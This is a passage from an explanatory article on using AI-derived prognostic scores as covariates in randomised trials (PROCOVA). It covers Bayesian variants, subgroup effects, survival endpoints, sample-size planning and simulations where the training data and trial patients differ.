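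A few extreme scores can also distort the results. The EMA notes that a complex model may turn unremarkable baseline values into a skewed score with outliers. Suppose a trial has 20 patients in each group. For 39 of them, scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and outcomes rise by 1 point per point of score. The remaining patient, in the drug group, has a score of 10 but an average outcome. That one patient reduces b1 from 1 to about 0.28, which makes adjustment much less useful for the other 39.

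Statisticians can guard against this by setting limits on the score before the trial, such as the range of predictions in the training data. A capped score is still a fixed function of baseline data, so randomisation still gives the same protection. The EMA recommends checking how much the results depend on individual patients. Removing patients because doing so makes the drug look better would bring back the problem of choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

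### Binary outcomes and survival times

Statisticians often use generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, to analyse yes-or-no outcomes (such as recovery) and counts (such as the number of seizures). Adding a prognostic score to one of these models can change which treatment effect it estimates.

A marginal effect compares what would happen if the whole trial population took the drug with what would happen if nobody did. A conditional effect makes the same comparison among people who have the same score. In the earlier example, the odds ratio for recovery was 4 within each half of the population but 3.4 in the whole population. The correct conditional effect is 4 and the correct marginal effect is 3.4, so neither number is biased. However, a trial designed to estimate the marginal effect should not report the conditional one just because statisticians added a score to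 the analysis.

Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues keep the marginal effect as the target. They fit a generalised linear model that includes treatment and the score, and use it to predict each patient's outcome both on the drug and on the control. They then average each set of predictions and calculate the effect from the two averages.

In the recovery example, suppose the score perfectly identifies which half of the population each patient belongs to. The model predicts a recovery rate of 20% for one half and 50% for the other on control, and 50% and 80% on the drug. The averages are 35% on control and 65% on the drug. The odds ratio from these averages is (0.65/0.35) ÷ (0.35/0.65), or about 3.4. If the score were pure noise, the model would predict about 35% on control and 65% on the drug for everyone, and the odds ratio would still be about 3.4.

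The method works even if the logistic model is wrong. When the model includes a constant and a treatment term, fitting it makes the average predicted probability in each group equal the proportion of patients in that group who recovered. Randomisation gives the groups similar distributions of scores, so in a large trial the predictions for each treatment also average to the correct value across all patients. Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues extended the existing theory to negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more widely than a simpler model allows.

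In a worst-case test, the scores were shuffled among simulated patients, which destroyed any predictive value. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% in trials of 100 to 400 patients. In the real diabetes trial, the estimated ratio of episode rates was 0.906 with the score and 0.907 without it. The normal approximation behind the confidence intervals may be poor when an outcome is rare.

Survival times raise a similar problem. Trials often summarise them with a hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events among patients who have not yet had an event. Suppose half the patients are at high risk, with a hazard of death of 1 per year, and half are at low risk, with a hazard of 0.1 per year. A drug halves the hazard for everyone.

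At the start of the trial, the hazard ratio is 0.5 in the whole population and in each half. High-risk patients die sooner, and fastest in the control group, so after two years they make up 14% of the survivors in the control group and 29% in the drug group. This difference raises the overall hazard ratio at that time to 0.79. A Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, gives a weighted average of these changing ratios if treatment is its only covariate. Adding a good prognostic score moves the estimate towards 0.5.

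*Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints*, published in May 2026, avoids this by leaving the score out of the Cox model. Its method starts from the log-rank test, which compares the number of events in each group with the number expected if the treatments were equivalent. Each patient contributes to this comparison according to when they had an event or left the study. A linear regression in each group estimates how much of the contribution the score predicts, and the method subtracts the part due to imbalance in the scores. In outline, the hazard ratio comes from solving

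U(θ) − correction = 0

θ is the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and U(θ) = 0 is the equation that an ordinary Cox model with only treatment would solve. The correction does not contain θ. Like the correction in ANCOVA, it averages zero because of randomisation and shrinks as the trial grows. The adjusted estimate therefore approaches the same marginal hazard ratio as the unadjusted one.

The method was tested in seven simulated scenarios, including one where the historical data were useless and one where they lacked an important covariate. In trials of 200 and 400 patients, its false positive rate was between 4.6% and 5.3%. The method assumes that, within each group, the reasons patients leave the study are unrelated to when they would have had an event. Randomisation cannot guarantee this, but an unadjusted analysis requires the same assumption.

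A re-analysis of a colorectal cancer trial with 1,186 patients shows why sponsors still have to choose the analysis method before seeing the results. Adjustment moved the hazard ratio for death only from 0.907 to 0.899, but it reduced the one-sided p-value from 0.076 to 0.044. This re-analysis was illustrative rather than confirmatory, but in a real application, a regulator would need to know that the sponsor had chosen the adjusted analysis in advance.

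### Effects in subgroups

The main PROCOVA regression has one treatment coefficient, which estimates the average effect across the whole trial, so it does not give an unbiased estimate for each subgroup. Suppose a drug reduces decline by 4 points in carriers of a gene and has no effect in non-carriers, and the two groups are equally common. The regression would estimate a benefit of about 2 points, which is the correct average for the trial population but not the effect in either subgroup.

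Adding a separate treatment coefficient for carriers can introduce another error if statisticians rely on the score to account for differences in prognosis. Suppose carriers on placebo decline by 2 points more than non-carriers, the score does not reflect this difference, and the drug reduces decline by 3 points in everyone. If the model lets the treatment effect differ between the subgroups but has no term for their difference in prognosis, the whole 2-point difference appears as a difference in the drug's effect. The estimated benefit is then 4 points in non-carriers and 2 in carriers.

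Including a term for carrier status removes this bias in large trials. However, if carrier status is closely related to the score, the regression may not separate their effects well. Unlearn's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* warns that this overlap can make subgroup estimates less accurate.

Unlearn recommends running a separate ANCOVA with the score as a covariate in each subgroup, then comparing the estimates to see whether the treatment effect differs. Randomisation keeps the comparison within each subgroup fair if the subgroups are defined by baseline data, but not if they are defined by what happened later, such as whether patients tolerated the drug.

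Analysing subgroups separately is less precise than analysing the whole trial. If a trial splits into two equal subgroups, the difference between their estimated effects has about twice the standard error of the overall effect. Adjusting for the score may also help less within a subgroup. For example, a score that predicts well mainly because it separates mild from severe disease will be less useful among patients who all have severe disease. The EMA recommends additional power calculations when a sponsor expects the drug to work differently in an important subgroup.

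### Bayesian PROCOVA

Standard PROCOVA uses the scores only to account for differences between patients. The scores also predict the control group's average outcome, but ANCOVA doesn't use that prediction because the intercept, b0, absorbs any overall error. A Bayesian version of PROCOVA uses the prediction to gain more power, but loses some of the protection that b0 provided.

Walsh, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian prognostic covariate adjustment*, write the regression so that the intercept has a direct meaning:

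Y = β0 + β1·treatment + β2·(score − average score) + average score + error

β1 is the treatment effect, and β0 is the average error of the model's predictions for control patients. Before the trial, statisticians give β0 a prior distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. This λ has nothing to do with the deflation factor used to plan a trial's size. If λ is very large, the result is ordinary PROCOVA. If λ is close to zero, the analysis treats the predictions as correct on average and makes almost no use of the actual control group, much like a trial without one.

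The prior has about the same weight as 1/λ² extra control patients, or 100 if λ = 0.1. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, this cuts the variance that the analysis reports by a quarter. If the predictions are correct on average, the residual standard deviation is 9 points and the drug has an effect of 3 points, power rises from about 65% to 80%.

The false positive rate depends on how far the predictions are from the control group's true average:

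| Average prediction error | PROCOVA | Bayesian PROCOVA, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 3% |
| 0.9 points | 5% | 5% |
| 2 points | 5% | 13% |

In the middle row, the error equals λσ. Walsh and colleagues proved that the type I error rate is approximately controlled up to that limit. Beyond it, the prior pulls the estimate too far towards the faulty predictions. A 2-point error in the opposite direction would instead hide part of the 3-point benefit and reduce power to about 44%, well below that of ordinary PROCOVA.

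Walsh and colleagues suggest choosing λ from the model's average errors in past trials. This is reasonable if there are many similar trials, but a recent change in standard care could produce a larger error than any seen in those trials. Sponsors can at least calculate the consequences of such an error in advance. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) derives both error rates for a simpler analysis that uses a prior for the placebo group's average but assumes no prior knowledge of the treatment effect.

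Unlearn later developed a version that can rely less on historical data when they conflict with the trial's data. *Bayesian Prognostic Covariate Adjustment With Additive Mixture Priors* (2024) combines an informative prior, based on historical scores and outcomes, with one that carries little information. The trial's data determine how much weight each prior receives. Statisticians can specify the whole procedure in advance, whereas some earlier methods used the trial's own results to set the prior.

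In simulations with 25 to 250 trial patients, bias was small in nearly all settings except small trials where the predictions had a mild to moderate average error. Such an error is hard to detect, as it is with other ways of borrowing historical data. Weakening the informative prior reduced the bias but also lost some precision. For example, the prior can be weakened so that 500 historical patients give the predicted average only as much weight as about 22 would.

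Better tuning can reduce this trade-off but not eliminate it. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved in 2020, under very general conditions, that no method of borrowing historical outcomes can increase power while keeping the type I error rate at its intended level for every possible true control average. Bayesian PROCOVA may still be worthwhile in an early trial or a rare disease, where patients are scarce and a sponsor can justify a higher risk of a false positive. But it lacks ordinary PROCOVA's guarantee, even when both use the same score.

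## How overfitting and population mismatch reduce precision and power

In ordinary PROCOVA, overfitting and population mismatch can make the estimated effect less precise, but they do not bias it. Both tend to lower the correlation between the score and the outcome, so adjustment removes less of the variation between patients. If a sponsor has enrolled fewer patients because it expected a higher correlation, the trial will have less power than planned.

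### How the correlation determines the sample size

Schuler and colleagues derived an upper limit on the variance of the adjusted estimate that allows the score to predict better in one group than in the other. For a trial of n patients, of whom a fraction π receive the drug, the limit is

(1/n) × [σ₁²/π + σ₀²/(1 − π) − π(1 − π)(R₁σ₁/π + R₀σ₀/(1 − π))²]

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of outcomes on the drug and on control, and R₁ and R₀ are the score's correlations with those outcomes. The first two terms give the variance of the raw difference in means, and the last term is the part that adjustment removes. The formula applies to large trials analysed with a regression that gives the score a separate slope in each group. Adjusting for other covariates can reduce the variance further.

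If both groups have the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation R, the limit simplifies to

σ²(1 − R²) / (nπ(1 − π))

Without adjustment, the variance is σ²/(nπ(1 − π)), so the limit agrees with the 1 − R² rule of thumb for sample size. The rule holds for any drug effect size, target power or split between groups.

If the two groups differ only in the correlation between score and outcome, the variance falls by a fraction (πR₀ + (1 − π)R₁)², where π is the share of patients given the drug and R₀ and R₁ are the correlations on control and on the drug. If R₀ is 0.5 and R₁ is 0.3, the reduction is 16% with equal groups, compared with 25% if the correlation were 0.5 in both. It is 19% if two-thirds of patients receive the drug and 13% if one-third do. The smaller group's correlation counts for more because that group's average is less certain. This helps sponsors who use a score to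 justify a small control group, since the model should predict best in control patients.

Trial planners rarely have data on patients taking a new drug. Schuler and colleagues therefore suggest assuming the same correlation between score and outcome in both groups or, more cautiously, a slightly lower one in the drug group.

### The best possible score

If the drug has the same effect on everyone, the best score is E[Y₀ | X], the expected outcome on control given the baseline data. Schuler and colleagues proved that adjusting for this score gives the lowest large-sample variance of any regular and asymptotically linear estimator that uses the same baseline data, a class that includes practically every standard method.

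A further theorem covers learned models, which only approximate the ideal score, under two main conditions. The model's average squared distance from the ideal score must approach zero as the historical data grow, and the historical dataset must grow at least in proportion to the trial. These conditions are stricter than the one Seya and Taguri needed for a valid confidence interval, which allows the model to converge to a wrong function. If standard care has changed, a model trained on old records will usually converge to a wrong function, and adding more old records will not correct it.

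When the drug's effect varies between patients, the best analysis adjusts for two scores, the predicted outcome on control and the predicted outcome on the drug. For generalised linear models, a 2025 paper describing the R package *postcard* reports a similar optimality result if the effect is constant on the model's scale, such as the log odds in logistic regression.

A model can fall short of a high correlation in two ways, which a simple product separates:

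R = q × R_max

R_max is the correlation between the ideal score and the outcome, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from the baseline data. The correlation between the model's score and the ideal score is q. *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials* (Siegfried, Senn and Hothorn, 2021) uses these two quantities to show that a trial needs about (1 − q²R_max²) times as many patients as it would without adjustment. If the ideal score explains half of the outcome variance and q is 0.8, the trial needs 68% as many patients. Reducing the sample size by a fifth requires an ideal score that explains at least 31% of the variance when q is 0.8, and at least 56% when q is 0.6.

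Overfitting lowers q. For example, if outcomes have a variance of 100 and the ideal score explains 25 of it, R_max is 0.5. Suppose an overfitted model's score equals the ideal score plus random error that also has a variance of 25. The score's variance is then twice that of the ideal score, so ANCOVA estimates its coefficient, b1, as 0.5 instead of 1. The smaller coefficient corrects for the excess spread, but it shrinks the useful and random parts of the score equally. Adjustment therefore reduces the variance by 12.5% instead of 25%, and R is 0.35.

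Population mismatch can lower q, R_max or both.

### What ordinary covariates already capture

Most trials could adjust for a few baseline covariates without an AI model, so the useful comparison is often with ordinary ANCOVA. Schuler and colleagues proved that in a large trial, adding a score to a regression improves precision only if the score contains something that a linear combination of the other covariates misses. This extra part is the residual from regressing the score on those covariates, and the gain depends on how strongly it correlates with the outcome.

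A score that predicts well can still add little beyond the baseline covariates. In Schuler and colleagues' Alzheimer's training data, the random forest's predictions had a cross-validated correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, compared with 0.39 for one component of the baseline cognitive test. By the 1 − R² rule, adjusting for the forest's score would reduce the variance of the treatment effect estimate by 19%, and adjusting for the single component would reduce it by 15%.

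A language model added even less in an online platform experiment described in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026). The outcome was how many times each of 5,000 users completed an action the platform wanted to encourage. Adjusting for the model's prediction, which it based on users' past activity, reduced the variance by 1.3%. Adjusting for the same outcome measured before the experiment reduced it by 15.5%, and adjusting for both reduced it by 16.4%.

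Evidence from medicine is similar. In *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 50 completed trials with 29,094 participants. Adjusting for covariates reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for binary ones, and machine learning methods were no more precise than simple regression. They think this is probably because many trial datasets lack the complex relationships that flexible methods exploit. However, these methods learned only from each trial's own patients, fewer than 600 on average. A model trained on thousands of past patients might detect curved relationships and interactions that a single trial cannot reveal.

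A purely linear score can still be useful in a small trial because it replaces many coefficients with one. Siegfried and colleagues calculated that, in a trial of n patients, fitting k covariates instead of a single score multiplies the expected variance by (n − 4)/(n − 3 − k) if both predict the outcome equally well. Ten covariates therefore increase the variance by about 10% in a trial of 100 patients but only 2% in a trial of 400. They conclude that ordinary ANCOVA is preferable when the trial is large and has only a few prognostic covariates.

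Sponsors can adjust for both the score and the covariates. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* recommends keeping the covariates alongside the score, which increased power in its simulations when the score captured only part of the external information. The EMA warns that overlap between the score and the covariates could make the estimated coefficients less precise, possibly by enough to outweigh the benefit. This loss of precision affects the treatment effect much less than the covariates' own coefficients, because randomisation keeps treatment unrelated to the score and the covariates. Siegfried and colleagues' formula, which holds even if the covariates are correlated, implies that adding a score to five covariates in a trial of 300 patients raises the expected variance by only about 0.3% if the score adds no prognostic information.

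### Which prediction errors matter

Statisticians who test a prediction model usually check its calibration, meaning whether predicted outcomes match actual outcomes on average and across the range of predictions. Poor calibration matters a great deal when a doctor tells a patient what to expect, but much less in ANCOVA, because b0 and b1 absorb any error in the level and scale of the predictions.

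Errors in the shape of a relationship, or in the relative weights of the covariates, reduce precision because the single coefficient that the trial estimates for the score cannot correct them. The EMA called the fixed weights a drawback of PROCOVA. It gave the example of a model that fits a straight line to an outcome that depends on the square of a covariate. The slope of the best line depends on which patients are in the data, so a slope learned from the training population may be wrong for the trial.

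With only one covariate, this does no harm, because the score is a straight-line function of X and re-estimating b1 gives exactly the same fit as putting X into the regression directly. The EMA's concern applies when there are two covariates.

Suppose the outcome is Y = X₁² + X₂² plus noise, and both covariates range evenly and independently from 0 to 1 in the training data. The best straight line for each square has a slope of 1, so a linear model's score is X₁ + X₂, apart from a constant. In the trial, X₂ still ranges from 0 to 1, but X₁ ranges from 1 to 2, where its square rises more steeply, so the best linear combination becomes 3X₁ + X₂. ANCOVA can only multiply the whole score by one number, and the best fit it can reach is 2X₁ + 2X₂.

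Each covariate has a variance of 1/12, so the best linear combination explains a variance of (3² + 1²)/12 = 10/12, while the rescaled score explains (2² + 2²)/12 = 8/12. The score therefore explains 80% as much variance as ordinary ANCOVA. If ordinary ANCOVA reduced the variance of the estimated effect by 25%, the score would reduce it by 20%. Because using the score means estimating only one fewer coefficient here, ordinary ANCOVA would be better in any trial of more than about 20 patients.

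A random forest could do much worse. Its trees predict by averaging the outcomes of similar training patients, so they treat any value of X₁ above 1 as if it were close to 1. Even a forest that had learned both curves perfectly between 0 and 1 would give a score that varied only with X₂ in this trial. That score would explain about 11% as much as the best linear combination. Adding X₁ to the regression as a separate covariate would recover the rest.

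Developers can also underestimate a score's value by choosing the wrong measure of accuracy. Schuler and colleagues equate the saving in sample size with the model's out-of-sample R², the share of outcome variance that its predictions explain in new patients. This is correct only if the predictions are on the right scale, because ANCOVA rescales them, whereas out-of-sample R² penalises errors of scale. Siegfried and colleagues considered a score with the same variance as the ideal score and a correlation of q < 1 with it. Its out-of-sample R² is (2q − 1)R_max², but ANCOVA reduces the variance by q²R_max². If the ideal score explains half of the variance (R_max² = 0.5) and q is 0.6, these figures are 10% and 18%. If q is 0.4, out-of-sample R² is −10%, which suggests a harmful model, but ANCOVA would still reduce the variance by 8%.

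Random forests were trained on 50, 100 or 10,000 simulated historical patients, and their scores were used in simulated trials of 1,000. The formula with q², the squared correlation between the score and the outcome, closely matched the variance reduction in these trials, while the formula based on out-of-sample R² underestimated it. q² is therefore the better figure for planning.

### Methods that do not rescale the score

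Some methods for combining AI predictions with experimental data subtract each prediction in full, which amounts to fixing b1 at 1. The simplest version of prediction-powered inference does this. Randomisation still prevents bias, but a poor score can make the estimate less precise than the raw difference in means.

The overfitted score described above had an ideal part with a variance of 25 and random error with a variance of 25. Subtracting the full score, which fixes its coefficient at 1, removes 25 units of variance from the outcomes and adds 25 back, so the analysis gains nothing. In general, a fixed coefficient of 1 helps only if ANCOVA would have estimated b1 as more than 0.5. When predictions and outcomes have the same standard deviation, R must exceed 0.5. Fixing the coefficient then multiplies the variance by 2(1 − R), whereas re-estimating it multiplies the variance by 1 − R².

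Arbour and colleagues (June 2026) compared the two approaches in a pair of survey experiments with 600 participants each. The experiments tested whether opt-in or opt-out framing changed people's choices about organ donation and green energy. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 predicted each person's choice from a profile based on their answers to 500 earlier questions.

| Experiment | R | Change in variance, coefficient fixed at 1 | Change in variance, coefficient re-estimated |
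|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | 0.13 | +36% | −2.1% |
| Green energy | 0.37 | +8% | −13.7% |

The results with a re-estimated coefficient are close to what the 1 − R² rule gives. With a fixed coefficient, variance increased by less than the 74% and 26% that 2(1 − R) would give, probably because the predictions varied less than the actual choices. These were surveys, not drug trials, but the same algebra applies. A correlation of 0.37 is similar to that of the Alzheimer's scores, so a company that subtracted such predictions in full could lose precision, even though using them as a covariate in ANCOVA would have improved it.

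### Trials that enrol similar patients

Even a correct model's scores can correlate less strongly with outcomes in a trial than in its training data if the trial's patients are more alike. This effect, called range restriction, is common in drug trials because their entry criteria often exclude the mildest and most severe cases.

Suppose outcomes in a broad population have a variance of 100, of which the score explains 25, so R is 0.5. A trial enrols a narrower group in which the score's variance is halved to 12.5. The other 75 units of variance, which nobody could predict, are unchanged. The score now explains 12.5 units out of 87.5, or 14%, and R is 0.38. The model still has the right weights and makes no systematic errors, so q is still 1, and R has fallen only because R_max has.

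Range restriction does not necessarily reduce power. Outcomes vary less in the narrower population before adjustment, and adjustment leaves the same 75 units of variance in both populations. A planner who took both the outcome variance and R from the broad population would have expected those 75 units.

Taking the outcome variance and R from different populations can leave a trial underpowered. For example, a planner might take the outcome variance of 87.5 from recent trials with the same entry criteria, and R = 0.5 from a broad patient database. The planner would then expect a variance after adjustment of 87.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = 65.6, when the true value is 75. A trial planned for 80% power would have about 75%. Estimating both numbers in patients who meet the trial's entry criteria avoids this error.

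### When adjustment makes an estimate less precise

On average, adjusting for a useless score raises the variance by about 3% in a trial of 40 patients and by 0.3% in a trial of 400. In the smaller trial, adjustment is worthwhile only if R exceeds about 0.16.

A score can also raise the variance in a large trial if the groups are unequal and the regression has a single slope for both. Schuler and colleagues give an example in which five-sixths of the patients receive the drug. The outcome rises by 4 points per standard deviation of the score on the drug, but by only 1 point on control. The regression's single slope is an average dominated by the larger group:

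(5/6) × 4 + (1/6) × 1 = 3.5

The slope that minimises the variance uses the weights the other way round, since chance imbalances matter most in the small group:

(1/6) × 4 + (5/6) × 1 = 1.5

Adjustment reduces the variance only if the slope is less than twice the best value, which here is 3. The regression overcorrects so much that the raw difference in means would be more precise.

Schuler and colleagues suggest that such cases are rare, and the same calculation supports this. When one group has twice as many patients as the other, a single slope raises the variance only if the score predicts in opposite directions in the two groups. When the groups are equal in size, a single slope never raises the variance in a large trial, because the two sets of weights are the same.

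Statisticians can remove the risk by adding an interaction term (the product of treatment and the centred score), which gives each group its own slope. In large samples, this analysis is never less precise than the raw difference or the single-slope version. It requires estimating one more coefficient, so the single-slope version may be better for a small trial with equal groups.

### Estimators that also learn from the trial

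PROCOVA freezes the model before the trial begins. Other methods apply machine learning to the trial's own data, so they can learn relationships that differ from those in the historical data. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), for example, uses a model fitted to the trial data to predict each patient's outcome under both treatments, then corrects the average predictions using the observed outcomes. In a large enough trial, TMLE reaches the lowest possible variance even if the drug's effect varies between patients.

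A historical score cannot improve on that limit. *Prognostic Adjustment with Efficient Estimators to Unbiasedly Leverage Historical Data* (Liao, Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the score is only a function of baseline data that TMLE already uses. With enough patients, TMLE would learn everything useful in the score from the trial data. A small trial has too few patients for this, so adding the score as another covariate helps.

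They tested this in simulated trials of 250 patients, with 1,000 historical patients and a drug effect that varied strongly between individuals.

| Analysis | Variance without score | Variance with score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in means | 9.5 | – |
| Linear regression | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| TMLE | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Linear regression gained almost nothing from the score, which predicted outcomes on control well but had no simple linear relationship with outcomes on the drug. TMLE could estimate the relationship from the trial data. Adding the score to TMLE raised power by 11% with 250 patients and by 80% with 100. Each simulation was repeated only 200 times, so these percentages are rough, but the theory also predicts a larger benefit in smaller trials.

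Liao and colleagues then re-analysed the diabetes trial of 419 people described earlier, this time using long-term blood sugar as the outcome. They trained several kinds of model on 3,311 patients from earlier trials and kept the one that predicted best, a linear model. Adding its score to a linear regression that already contained the same covariates left the standard error unchanged at 0.157. Adding it to TMLE lowered the standard error from 0.150 to 0.145.

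In random subsets of 100 patients, the score made more difference to TMLE, lowering its average standard error from 0.349 to 0.307. Linear regression with all the covariates had a standard error of 0.438, higher than the unadjusted analysis's 0.399, because fitting many coefficients to 100 patients lost more precision than the covariates provided.

TMLE does not remove the need for relevant historical data. If the relationships in the historical data no longer hold, the score is a less useful starting point, and the trial may be too small for TMLE to learn the new ones.

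### Planning around an optimistic correlation

Suppose a trial without adjustment would need 400 patients for 80% power. The sponsor expects a score to correlate at 0.5 with the outcome, so it enrols 300 patients, 25% fewer. The table compares this choice with enrolling all 400 patients and using the score only in the analysis.

| Actual R | Power with 300 patients | Power with 400 patients |
|---|---|---|
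| 0.5 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 82% |
| 0 | 68% | 80% |

If the actual correlation is 0.3, the smaller trial has 72% power instead of 80%. It is underpowered because it enrolled too few patients, and removing the score from the analysis would lower the power of its 300 patients further, to 68%. The EMA warns that optimistic assumptions of this kind can produce inconclusive trials. It also observes that most sponsors ignore any gain from covariates when they plan a trial, so their actual power may be higher than planned.

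Planning for a larger reduction in sample size risks a larger loss of power. A sponsor that expected R = 0.7 would enrol only 204 patients, and power would fall to about 64% if R were 0.5 and to 52% if the score were useless.

A trial can have too few patients even when the model performs exactly as expected in the control group, because the score may predict outcomes less well in patients on the drug. If the correlation between score and outcome is 0.5 in the control group but 0.3 in the drug group, a trial with equal groups has the same power as one with an overall correlation of 0.4. With 300 patients, that power is 75%.

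Multiplying the expected correlation by a deflation factor of 0.9 provides some protection against overestimating it. The sponsor would then plan for R = 0.45 and enrol about 319 patients, which gives roughly 75% power if R turns out to be 0.3.

Keeping ordinary covariates in the regression also limits the loss. If their combined correlation with the outcome is 0.4, the trial of 300 patients has about 75% power even when the score adds nothing. The regression estimates these covariates' weights from the trial data, so it matters less if their relationship with the outcome has changed since the model was trained.

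A sponsor can also check the correlation while the trial is running. Siegfried and colleagues suggest an interim analysis that compares the control patients' scores with their outcomes. This could leave time to enrol more people, although early estimates from a small control group would be imprecise. With 50 control patients and a true correlation of 0.3, the estimate could easily fall between about 0 and 0.5.

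## What simulations show when the training data and the trial differ

In a simulation, statisticians set the drug's true effect, so they can measure how far each estimate falls from it. They can also train a prognostic model on one kind of patient and run trials on another. When several groups tested prognostic scores this way, mismatches between the training and trial patients did not noticeably bias the adjusted estimates, but large mismatches removed most of the precision gained by adjusting for the score.

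### The simulations submitted to the EMA

Unlearn's application to the EMA included four simulated scenarios. The outcome changes in a straight line with the covariates in the linear scenario and along a curve in the non-linear one. In the heterogeneous scenario, the drug's effect varies between patients. In the shifted scenario, the model is trained on patients whose covariates lie in a different range from those of the trial's patients.

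For each scenario, Unlearn trained a random forest on simulated historical controls and used it to score a simulated trial of 500 patients, half of them on the drug. It repeated the process 10,000 times and calculated the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimated and true effects. For an unbiased estimate, this equals the variance. The perfect score in the table is the ideal score, E[Y₀ | X], which can be known only when the data are simulated.

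| Scenario | No adjustment | Forest score | Perfect score | Covariates only | Covariates and forest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.49 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Non-linear | 7.73 | 1.85 | 0.82 | 5.11 | 1.82 |
| Heterogeneous | 5.54 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.98 | 2.19 |
| Shifted | 7.65 | 6.79 | 0.82 | 5.00 | 4.86 |

When the historical patients resembled the trial patients, the forest score reduced the error in the non-linear scenario by 76%. In the scenario where they differed, it reduced the error by only 11%, although a perfect score would still have removed almost 90%. When the regression already contained the baseline covariates, adding the score reduced the error by a further 64% if the patients were similar and 3% if they differed.

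A sponsor who planned a trial around the 76% reduction would enrol about a quarter of the patients that an unadjusted analysis needs. If the shifted scenario then proved true, the trial would have about 31% power instead of 80%.

Unlearn described the shifted scenario as a model overfitting to the population in its training data. This is a loose use of "overfitting", which usually means learning chance features of the training data. The forest's main problem was different, and adding more historical patients from the same range would not have fixed it.

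### Why the random forest could not extrapolate

As in the earlier example with two covariates, a forest's predictions stay flat outside the range of its training data. Each tree sorts patients by thresholds, such as whether a covariate is above −0.3, and all the thresholds lie within that range. Averaging many trees does not change this, because they all learned from data in the same range.

Schuler and colleagues published a version of these simulations with the full settings. They used ten covariates, 10,000 historical controls and a forest of 1,000 trees. In the shifted scenario, each covariate ranged from −2 to 0 in the historical data and from −1 to 1 in the trial. Half the trial's patients were outside the training range on any one covariate. Only about one patient in 1,000 was within the range on all ten, so most trials of 500 patients had none.

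The formula for the outcome made the problem worse. If S is the sum of the ten covariates, the expected outcome on control is

0.5S² + S

This is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at S = −1. The historical patients had an average S of −10, where the outcome falls by about 9 points for each unit increase in S. The trial's patients had an average S of 0, where the outcome rises by about 1 point per unit. The forest therefore learned to predict lower outcomes for higher covariate values, which was wrong on average in the trial. ANCOVA can reverse a score by giving it a negative coefficient, which probably explains the 11% reduction that remained.

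A simple linear model trained on the same historical patients would have done better than the forest. It would have produced a score of roughly −9S. The ANCOVA coefficient for this score would then have been about −1/9, which recovers the best straight line for the trial. The calculated error would have been about 5.0, the same as from adjusting for the ten covariates directly.

Over the historical range, a straight line explains about 98% of the variation in outcomes, so neither model could have learned much about the bend at S = −1. A quadratic regression could have extrapolated correctly, but only because the simulated outcome was quadratic, and developers of a real model would not know the true shape of the relationship.

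### When the outcome changes instead of the patients

Schuler and colleagues also simulated a case, mathematically an outcome shift, in which the historical data recorded a different outcome from the trial's. The historical outcome followed 0.5S² − S, while the trial's followed 0.5S² + S.

On the EMA's scale, adding the score to the covariates reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.8, compared with a reduction from 5.1 to 1.7 without any mismatch. The score still helped because the forest had learned the curved part of the relationship, which had not changed. The straight-line part had reversed, but the trial's regression could estimate it again from the covariates. A perfect model of the historical outcome would have lost none of its benefit, because the two formulas differ only by 2S.

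This outcome shift therefore did less harm than the covariate shift. The harm depended on whether the trial's regression could correct the error, and a change in the curved part would have been harder to correct.

Liao and colleagues tested shifts with TMLE, the method that also learns from the trial's own data. Their unobserved shift changed a covariate that the model could not use. This covariate added a fixed number of points to some patients' outcomes, whatever their other characteristics, so the shift raised the average historical outcome and made outcomes more variable without changing the shape of the relationship the model had to learn. A large shift of this kind still made the score nearly uninformative, probably because the extra variation made the relationship hard to detect in a historical dataset of only 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence intervals kept their intended coverage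 in every scenario.

Similar results hold for other types of outcome. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Binary Outcomes Using Stratification* (2022) divides patients into five groups by their predicted chance of responding on control, then combines the treatment comparisons within the groups. In some simulations, the historical data underestimated the response rate, or the score's correlation with the outcome differed between the historical data and the trial. Coverage and type I error were similar to those of the unadjusted analysis, and the mean squared error was smaller. The grouping depends mainly on how the score ranks patients, so an error in the average prediction does little harm.

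For survival times, *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* derives a version of the R² rule. The number of events needed falls by a fraction approximately equal to the squared correlation, within the trial, between the score and each patient's contribution to the log-rank test.

### Shifts the model can and cannot see

In *A Tutorial on Improving RCT Power Using Prognostic Score Adjustment*, Højbjerre-Frandsen, Jeppesen and colleagues (2025) compared observed and unobserved shifts of two sizes. For each scenario, they simulated 500 pairs of datasets, each pair with 200 trial patients and 4,000 historical patients. Their prognostic model was a "discrete super learner", which tries several kinds of model and keeps the one that predicts best in cross-validation. Every ANCOVA also adjusted for the seven observed covariates.

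The largest term in a patient's expected outcome on control was 4.1 × sin|W₂|, where W₂ is a covariate. Two other variables, W₁ and U, could remove this term or reverse its sign. The model could use W₁ but not U. In the trial, both variables always had values that left the term unchanged. The table shows what the formulas imply for the historical patients and how much the score helped.

| Shift | Curve normal | Curve absent | Curve reversed | Benefit from the score |
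|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, observed (W₁) | 100% | 0% | 0% | Large |
| Large, observed (W₁) | 3% | 67% | 30% | Reduced |
| Small, unobserved (U) | 60% | 40% | 0% | Large |
| Large, unobserved (U) | 0% | 5% | 95% | Small |

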